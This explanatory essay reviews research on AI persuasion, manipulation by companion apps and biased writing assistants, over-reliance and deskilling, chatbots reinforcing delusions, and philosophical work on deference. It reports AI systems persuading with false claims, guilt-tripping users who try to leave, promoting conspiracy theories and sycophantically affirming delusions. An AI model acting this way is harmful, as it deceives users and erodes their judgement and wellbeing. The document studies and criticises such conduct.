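A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change. Votes are harder to move than opinions on policy. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a presidential candidate. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

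### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI system or a human, without being told which. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

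| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight hours on paid research. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

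The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as little and as slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Nobody can check 37 claims during a 14-minute chat, and participants were bad at noticing false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, so epistemic vigilance seems to have given people little protection.

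In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the AI had no instructions to raise money, and its advice had no reliable effect on giving. The contrast suggests that an AI system's influence depends heavily on what its operator tells it to do.

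The setting favoured the AI. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, and in these chats the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text. A friend or family doctor might also be more persuasive than a stranger. The participants were paid volunteers, whereas it is hard to get voters to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the policy questions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Someone who talks to a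 chatbot every day might not have time to return to her old opinion, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo replied with counterarguments aimed at that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. That would take someone from 80% sure to 64% sure, so a typical believer would have doubts but not give up the theory.

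In the political experiments, persuasion came with false claims, but there were almost none here. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false. By the trickery account, this was ordinary persuasion, even though the researchers had decided in advance which way they wanted people to move.

Later studies extended the method to harder cases. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) applied it to beliefs with centuries of religious and ethnic hostility behind them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied it to theories about events still developing, when there are fewer established facts to cite.

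AI systems can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for and against such theories. They concluded that people are not inherently better at resisting AI that misleads than AI that informs. But arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief and greatly improved the social media posts that participants wrote for the experiment, while arguments for the theories had little effect on the posts.

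Simple precautions helped a good deal. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A later conversation that corrected the false claims undid their effect. But whoever runs the system decides whether to use these precautions, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can use a model without them.

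### Goodbyes and suggested sentences

Companion apps can influence users less openly than a chatbot does in an argument about taxes, by manipulating them when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used manipulation to keep the user there, such as guilt, a hint of something interesting to come, or a role-played grab at the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

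The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people sent 0.2 more messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. When it pleaded that it existed only for them, they stayed 42 seconds. The paper's headline figure is that such replies increase engagement up to 14 times, which amounts to a few short messages.

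Curiosity explained why people stayed when the companion hinted at one more thing. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, even for replies that seemed designed to cause it. But participants had talked to their companion for only 15 minutes, and guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same one for a year. Anger explained some of the extra messages, because people stayed to tell the companion off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

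In another experiment, with 1,137 people, the guilt-inducing plea and the grab at the arm made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint of one more thing had neither effect, though people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that wants to keep its users would therefore have good reason to choose the hint. The audit can't show that any company chose it deliberately, because a model can pick up clingy behaviour from fiction or from how users have written a character.

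Writing assistants can change opinions even less visibly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

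*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most didn't notice the bias or its effect on them. The suggestions influenced people more when they appeared during writing than when the same material was given as a text to read. People may come to believe an argument partly because they have just made it themselves, and so have little reason to treat it as someone else's opinion.

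Warnings did not help. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the researchers had warned people to be careful before and after the writing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and labels on sycophantic AI failed similarly. People given a general warning know to be suspicious but not which sentence to doubt. The later correction in the conspiracy experiments was specific, which may be why it worked.

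### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union has banned some AI manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

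A manipulative technique breaks either rule only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. Under Article 5(1)(a), distortion means that someone becomes much less able to make an informed decision and so makes one she would not otherwise have made. The company need not have intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so the rules can also apply to an assistant that learns to manipulate by itself.

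Distortion is hard to prove because it depends on what a person would have done otherwise. Suppose 20 of every 100 customers buy the maker's glucose monitor after neutral advice, and 30 do so after advice that leaves out the faulty sensors. The selective advice probably caused about ten of those 30 purchases, but we can't tell which ones. Article 5(1)(a) also covers distortion of a group's behaviour, so a regulator could rely on the difference between the two groups. It would then need an experiment like Hackenburg's on a system that the company controls and can change at any time. Users can't easily help by complaining, since most people in the writing experiments didn't notice the influence.

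The need to show significant harm is a further obstacle. Someone whose monitor fails during the night could be in serious danger, but a user who stays on an app for another 80 seconds has lost very little. The Act's introductory text covers harm that builds up over time, but a regulator relying on it would have to separate the app's effect over many months from everything else happening in a lonely person's life.

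According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include companions designed to be engaging, as long as they avoid manipulative or deceptive practices. Another is a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Many philosophers would still call that manipulation, and some would object to it even though it helps the smoker.

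Consumer law may be more useful against a sales assistant that hides facts. EU rules on unfair commercial practices already forbid traders from leaving out information that customers need to make a decision, and they don't require anyone to prove significant harm.

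## Handing decisions to AI and losing the skill to make them

People ask AI systems which job to take, how to answer an angry sister and whether to leave a partner. Many then follow the advice, so it can influence their decisions without anyone manipulating them. Whether this harms them depends partly on how good the advice is and partly on how asking for it a few hundred times affects their own judgement.

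### Advice that people like and follow

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AI advice with some of the best advice that strangers offer online. They collected four replies to each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline: the top-rated human reply, another highly rated one, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Then 161 people with jobs in fields such as teaching, counselling and human resources ranked the replies without knowing who had written them. The participants ranked both models' replies above both human replies, and by a wider margin when asked which advice would do the most good in the long run. They preferred the models' replies even though they flagged them as AI-written far more often than the human ones.

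The paper calls these raters experts but says they may not be. They came from an online recruitment site and judged how helpful the advice looked, since nobody tried it. Presentation may also explain part of the models' lead. In a second study, with 49 raters, a language model edited the top Reddit replies while keeping their main message. The edited replies ranked highest overall, ahead of AI replies edited in the same way, though the AI replies ranked first on long-term benefit. But the editing nearly tripled the average length of the Reddit replies, from 113 words to 317, so it probably added some substance too.

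Financial advice is easier to check against a standard. Taha Choukhmane of MIT found that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*. The advice was weaker on how to adjust spending after a sudden change in income.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act on personal advice and end up better off. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. The higher figure may therefore partly reflect how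 readily people say yes to such a question.

Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the model's advice, and the rate did not clearly depend on how much was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people fail to adjust their reliance to the risk. But a serious problem is also a reason to act, and the researchers judged that only 0.09% of the model's messages might have been harmful. A safety filter blocked those messages before they reached anyone.

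Following the advice did not make people measurably happier. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

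This doesn't show that the advice was bad. Someone who uses a chatbot's advice to get a refund from her landlord has gained something, even if her answers to a mood questionnaire don't reflect it. The experiment also lacked comparison groups that got advice from a friend or no advice at all.

It can be hard even to tell which outcome is good. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a ten-day trial in which people who reflected on their careers with a GPT-4o agent ended up less committed to their plans than people who used a journal. Some may have lost confidence, while others may have noticed flaws in a bad plan.

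### Beliefs, values and actions

In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that are not her own, or acts against her own values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might mislead her by saying the land is only scrub. It might push her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs come before wildlife, when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might know the facts and what she wants but, short of time, submit a public comment written by the AI that misstates her position.

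The definition is about what happens to her in this case, not what she is able to do, since she could still have written the comment herself. Under this definition, an AI system that replaces her values with better ones also disempowers her, even if the influence is well meant. It is hard to say when a changed value is no longer her own, because people also change their values for good reasons after talking to friends.

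The researchers could rarely see what users valued or what they did after a conversation, so they mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm. They rated it as severe for beliefs if the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information, for value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to the assistant, and for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

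They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability, such as during a mental health crisis. None of these is harmful in itself. Patients rightly treat doctors as authorities, for example, but some Claude users called it "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions.

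### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out the clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest.

| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
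| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which kept the overall rates low.

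The assistant put users' beliefs at risk mainly by agreeing with what they already thought, or by claiming certainty about things it couldn't know, such as what an ex-boyfriend was feeling. It seldom invented facts. Where value judgements were at risk, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was toxic, and the assistant gave a firm verdict. The risk to actions came mostly from complete scripts. Some users asked for one romantic message after another, and the assistant supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending each one.

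Some people who had sent such messages later told the chatbot they regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them. The researchers found no signs of actual distortion in value judgements, but people wouldn't report a shift in their values that they hadn't noticed. The researchers consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound, since many users who regret a decision never tell the chatbot.

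The figures could also be too high, because rare events are hard to count with an imperfect classifier. A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. When the researchers compared the classifier's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other. But that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a conversation rated "severe" that should have been "moderate" would still meet it.

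Moderate or severe potential was more common when the amplifying factors were stronger. This supports the idea that these factors increase the risk. But the same model rated both the potential and the factors from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed troubling in one way may have got worse ratings in others.

The study also has no human comparison. A woman who asks her best friend whether her boyfriend is a narcissist may well be told that he obviously is, but nobody has rated a million such conversations. We therefore can't conclude from the 8% figure whether people would be better off discussing their relationship problems with someone else. Developers can still use it to see which topics need the most care.

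### Approval, and a rise over time

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got more approval than average, as did those with signs that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted. Approval was well below average only when users showed signs of having acted on or adopted values that were not their own, probably because those signs often included regret.

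A developer that trained directly on such ratings could make the problem worse, as with sycophancy. The researchers also tested a standard preference model on 360 invented prompts designed to lead an assistant into taking over. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't strongly encourage the behaviour but won't remove it either.

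The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within those topics. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole cause. People may have begun to trust Claude with more personal problems. Or, as the models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, making personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

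All these results come from one company's product, and they cover only single conversations, so they can't show how someone changes over a year of use. Other researchers can check whether the results hold for other chatbots by reusing the published rating instructions.

### Which skills people can afford to lose

People often lose nothing that matters when they hand part of a task to a tool. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. She has lost a skill but is just as able to see her situation accurately and act on her values.

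Losing a skill matters more when a person needs it to notice the tool's mistakes. Someone who has forgotten long division can safely use a calculator, because calculators hardly ever get it wrong. But she still needs a rough sense of the answer, or she won't notice that she typed an extra zero. A language model makes mistakes more often than a calculator, and they are harder to see, so its user needs to keep more of her own skill. Someone who always asks a chatbot what to say to her sister may stop working out what she thinks, and then have nothing to compare its draft against.

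The clearest evidence of such a loss among experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients prevent more cancers and deaths. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

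A fall of six percentage points would mean a missed diagnosis for about one patient in 17, but the margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill among doctors. It is also uncertain how much the software helps when it is on. Randomised trials found clear benefits, but more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on them, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

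Trainees may even learn from such software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with it later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. A beginner who sees polyps marked hundreds of times may learn what they look like, while an expert has less to learn and may stop looking as hard. But the study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

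### Four weeks of judging the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar loss in the general public. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They first judged four items alone, then judged them again after discussing them with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer, much as Costello and colleagues' chatbot had argued against conspiracy theories. Finally, the participants judged new items alone.

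| Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|
| After discussing an item with the chatbot, compared with before | +21 points on average |
| On new items just after using the chatbot, last session compared with first | −15.3 points |
| At the start of a session, last session compared with first | −6.8 points (could be chance) |

If people had lost a skill for good, they should also have done clearly worse at the start of later sessions. The larger drop came just after they had used the chatbot, so it looks more like tiredness or a temporary habit of leaving the work to the chatbot. The researchers mention both possibilities. The study had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could also have lowered the scores. Of the 105 people recruited, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks.

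People seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, but they did not get more of the real items right, as they should have if they had just begun to answer "real" more often.

Over the month, people also expressed agreement with the chatbot more often, in 20.9% of cases in the first session and 28.5% in the last. Agreeing was sensible in this experiment because the researchers had removed every item that the AI misjudged in testing. But it did not teach people to judge items without the chatbot. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who began as sceptics and came to feel that the AI was teaching them, although the group as a whole had not improved.

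In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a larger experiment, this one with a control group, in which nearly a thousand Turkish school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who could use an ordinary chat version solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower than them on an exam that nobody could use AI for. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. The students were learning new material, so the experiment shows that AI can stop people from gaining a skill, which is not quite the same as losing one they already have.

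Rani and colleagues also found that when the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better alone afterwards. This is weak evidence that hints work better than answers, because the researchers tested many conversational strategies and a few would look effective by chance. The students' results make it more believable.

### Small biases that grow

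People's judgement can also get worse when they pick up an AI system's mistakes. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied this in experiments with 1,401 people, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In one experiment, people glanced at 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time, which was slightly too often. An algorithm trained on their answers learned this bias and exaggerated it, classifying the group as sad about 65% of the time. When new participants did the task and saw the algorithm's answers, their own share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%.

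The bias grew more than when people learned from other people, and participants often underestimated how much the algorithm had influenced them. In another experiment, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so algorithms can spread good judgement as well as bad. Judging sad faces is very different from making decisions about a marriage. But if an assistant has learned from online advice to call difficult partners toxic slightly too often, its users could pick up the habit and repeat it in advice that later models learn from.

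### From reliance to weaker skill and back

These effects could reinforce each other. Suppose a woman judges 75% of headlines correctly and an AI system judges 80% correctly, so she gains five percentage points by following it. If a year of following it lowers her own accuracy to 65%, she now gains 15 points, even though the system hasn't improved. Her reliance on the system has given her more reason to keep using it, but it has also left her less able to judge headlines when the system fails or she has to decide without it.

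Researchers have measured parts of this loop, and several experiments suggest that using AI leads people to rely on it more. People agreed with the news chatbot more as the weeks passed, and Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use alone led people to think a chatbot more useful. The link from reliance to weaker skill has the most evidence, from the studies of Polish doctors, news judgements and Turkish students, but only the study of students randomly assigned people to work with or without AI.

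The last link, from weaker skill back to more reliance, is mostly a guess. Shaw and Nave found that people with lower reasoning scores accepted more of a chatbot's mistakes, but they tested each person only once. To confirm the whole loop, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and see whether those whose skills fell later checked the AI less.

Some people also seem to resist it. Of the 67 people in the news experiment, 15 treated the chatbot throughout as a second opinion on their own view, and another 8 grew more sceptical of it. Regular practice may protect people too. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that constant autopilot use was weakening their skills. A hospital could switch its software off for some colonoscopies, though those patients might get worse examinations.

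### Delusions reinforced by chatbots

The most alarming reports concern people who become deluded during long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 the *New York Times* wrote about Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him that it was.

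Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns in Claude conversations. In some, the assistant agreed that colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking the user, and in others that the user was a prophet or a god. The claims usually escalated as the conversation went on. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of what they now believed. The researchers relied on summaries written by a language model, which they admit were not always accurate. A single conversation also can't show whether the user was already ill when it began.

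Such cases are good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, especially when the full transcript shows it talking the person out of his doubts, but it is hard to estimate from them how often this happens. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 300,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on them, and many would probably talk to it about their delusions.

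OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure doesn't separate people whom the chatbot made worse from people who were ill anyway. Comparing how often psychosis develops in heavy users and in similar people who rarely use a chatbot would help, but researchers would still have to rule out that early illness makes people talk to chatbots more.

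One chatbot had agreed with Brooks for three weeks. He recovered after he described his theory to another, Google's Gemini, which told him the theory was almost certainly false.

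## When it is reasonable to rely on another's judgement

When the two chatbots gave conflicting answers, Brooks had no easy way to tell which one to trust. Philosophers have long disagreed about what someone in that position should do.

### Believing what one cannot check

In a 1784 essay on enlightenment, Kant told his readers, "Have courage to use your own understanding!" He complained that many people remain immature all their lives out of laziness and cowardice, letting a book think for them, a spiritual adviser act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. This makes it easy for others to set themselves up as their guardians. But Kant blamed people only if they lacked courage, so his complaint doesn't apply to a diabetic who relies on her doctor because she lacks the knowledge to understand how insulin works.

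Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such a person is right not to think for herself. His argument fits one of his own examples, laetrile, a supposed cancer drug made from apricot stones:

1. A cancer researcher has good evidence that laetrile doesn't cure cancer.
2. A patient hasn't done this research, couldn't do it and might not understand the results.
3. He does have good reason to believe that the researcher has done it properly.
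4. He therefore has good reason to believe that laetrile doesn't work.
5. If he thinks of an objection, the researcher can judge better than he can whether it is a good one.
6. So he would be irrational to overrule her and make up his own mind.

If step 4 were wrong, and people could rationally believe only what they had checked, a society would become less rational the more it discovered. Even scientists couldn't rationally believe some of their own papers. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years in total just collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

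A patient can check his doctor by asking other doctors, but then he depends on them. Hardwig adds that this chain of reliance must end with someone who has the evidence. The healer's patient could question ten satisfied followers without reaching anyone who has it. Hardwig still lets lay people refuse to defer if they suspect that an expert is lying or has a stake in the answer. These suspicions matter more to lay people than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the argument itself.

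Hardwig's oddest claim is that the researcher's word gives the patient a good reason to believe the researcher but no evidence about laetrile. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on each other but rejects this claim. He seems right, since a weather forecast is evidence of rain even to someone who knows no meteorology.

### Replacing one's own reasons

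Joseph Raz's theory of authority was mainly about law and government. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His test is whether people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by judging for themselves. A driver on an unfamiliar road already has reason not to kill anyone, and she will probably do better by obeying the speed limit than by working out a safe speed at every bend.

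Raz also claims that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh. Suppose a patient has to judge whether pairs of medicines are safe together. She is right 60% of the time, her pharmacist is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 54, only the pharmacist is right in 36, only the patient is right in 6, and both are wrong in 4. If she always follows him, she gets 90 right. If she weighs his view against her own and sticks to hers in a third of their disagreements, chosen no better than at random, she gets 80 right.

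Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for giving them authority over you. A neighbour may understand money far better than you do, but she has no right to order you to sell your house, and you don't have to answer to her if you refuse. An AI system could likewise be worth following without having a right to be obeyed.

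Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's theory from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. People can't check their senses and memory without using them, so she argues that they have to trust themselves. Since other people have similar faculties, consistency requires some trust in them too. A person should then treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that believing him is more likely to lead her to the truth, or to beliefs that survive her own reflection, than working things out herself. In a review of the book, Baril doubts the step from self-trust to trust in others. If someone offers you a cupcake for trusting yourself, that gives you no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to yours.

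In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) argues against the view that an authority's word replaces one's own reasons. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection, because the group taught her how to reflect. If a trusted pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men, on this view she has to set aside everything she knows about women, even though that knowledge could have shown her that he was wrong. If she later loses faith in him, she may have little other evidence, because she had no reason to collect any while she trusted him.

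Zagzebski replies that a patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour would stop regarding him as an authority. But Lackey points out that to do so, the patient has to weigh evidence by comparing the prescription with what she already knows about pills.

Lackey's answer to the argument from accuracy is also convincing. The patient could keep all her own reasons, follow the pharmacist in every case because his opinion outweighs hers, and still get 90 right. She could do better by overruling him only when she has a strong reason, such as an allergy missing from her records. If this happens in four of the 100 cases and she is right in three of them, she gets 92 right. But she has to be able to tell good advice from bad, and people often overestimate their ability to do this.

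Lackey would treat experts as advisers whose word is strong evidence, as a jury treats an expert witness. An adviser should be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. The diagnosis is right, but the oncologist can't explain or defend it.

Some philosophers still defend a limited version of replacement. Hexsel argues that people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases, and that this doesn't leave them defenceless against a predatory one. In practice the two sides may differ little over a good pharmacist, but they differ more over a healer, because the patient's best protection may be a reason of the patient's own, such as the memory of how ill he was before he started taking insulin.

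### Deferring on moral questions

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks whether you could decide if eating meat is permissible by trusting a friend's answer. Many people find this odd, though they would take the friend's word for a train time. One explanation is that the friend is no better placed to answer than you are. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014), it seems more sensible for a man to defer to a woman's judgement of sexist behaviour, because she has had more experience of it.

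Identifying moral experts remains a problem even with experience. Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, notes that we have no independent check on who gets moral questions right. We can see whether it rains when a forecaster says it will, but someone who doubts a moral adviser can only compare the advice with other moral opinions.

Hills gives a different explanation of the problem with moral deference, and it would apply even if we could identify an expert. Suppose a man visits his sick aunt only because his sister says he should. He does the right thing, but he may not see why it is right, and then he won't know what to do when a neighbour falls ill and his sister is away. His aunt might also reasonably prefer that he came because she was lonely. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that McGrath and Hills both think moral deference conflicts with acting in a morally worthy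 way.

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose the man decides wrongly in three out of ten cases like his aunt's, and his sister in one out of ten. If he insists on judging for himself, he triples the risk of doing wrong, and other people suffer for the sake of his moral development. Deferring can also protect him from making excuses. Paulina Sliwa observes that someone who worries that his judgement is biased can't rely on more thinking to correct it, because that thinking may be biased too.

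These positions are less opposed than they look. Robert Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, suggests that people might almost always have to defer when they can't work out the answer without great difficulty, but that reaching it themselves would still have been better. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* describes deference as a necessary part of moral education. The sister could tell her brother to go and also explain why, so that he needs her advice less next time.

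### Whose values are they?

Whether reliance harms autonomy depends on what makes a person's beliefs and values her own. Two cases help to test accounts of this. In one, a young journalist learns from her editor to care more about accuracy than about publishing first. In the other, the founder of a wellness group tells a woman lies about her friends and praises her each time she cuts one of them off. Two years later she has no friends outside the group, values loyalty to him above everything else and is perfectly happy.

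Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes fails this test, and the journalist passes it. But the founder's follower also passes, because she reflects on her loyalty and approves of it. Lackey's objection about closed communities also applies here. We could ask whether the follower would still approve if she knew about the lies, but that wouldn't help if a more skilful founder had isolated her without lying.

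John Christman looked instead at how a person came to have a value. His 1991 account requires that she would not have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it, and that her reflection is not distorted. This seems to give the right answer in both cases. The editor explained her corrections and let the journalist argue, whereas the woman would probably have resisted if she had seen at the start what the founder was doing. But it is hard to say when reflection is undistorted. Everyone's way of thinking comes partly from parents and teachers they didn't choose, and the journalist may have adopted her editor's standards partly to win the editor's approval.

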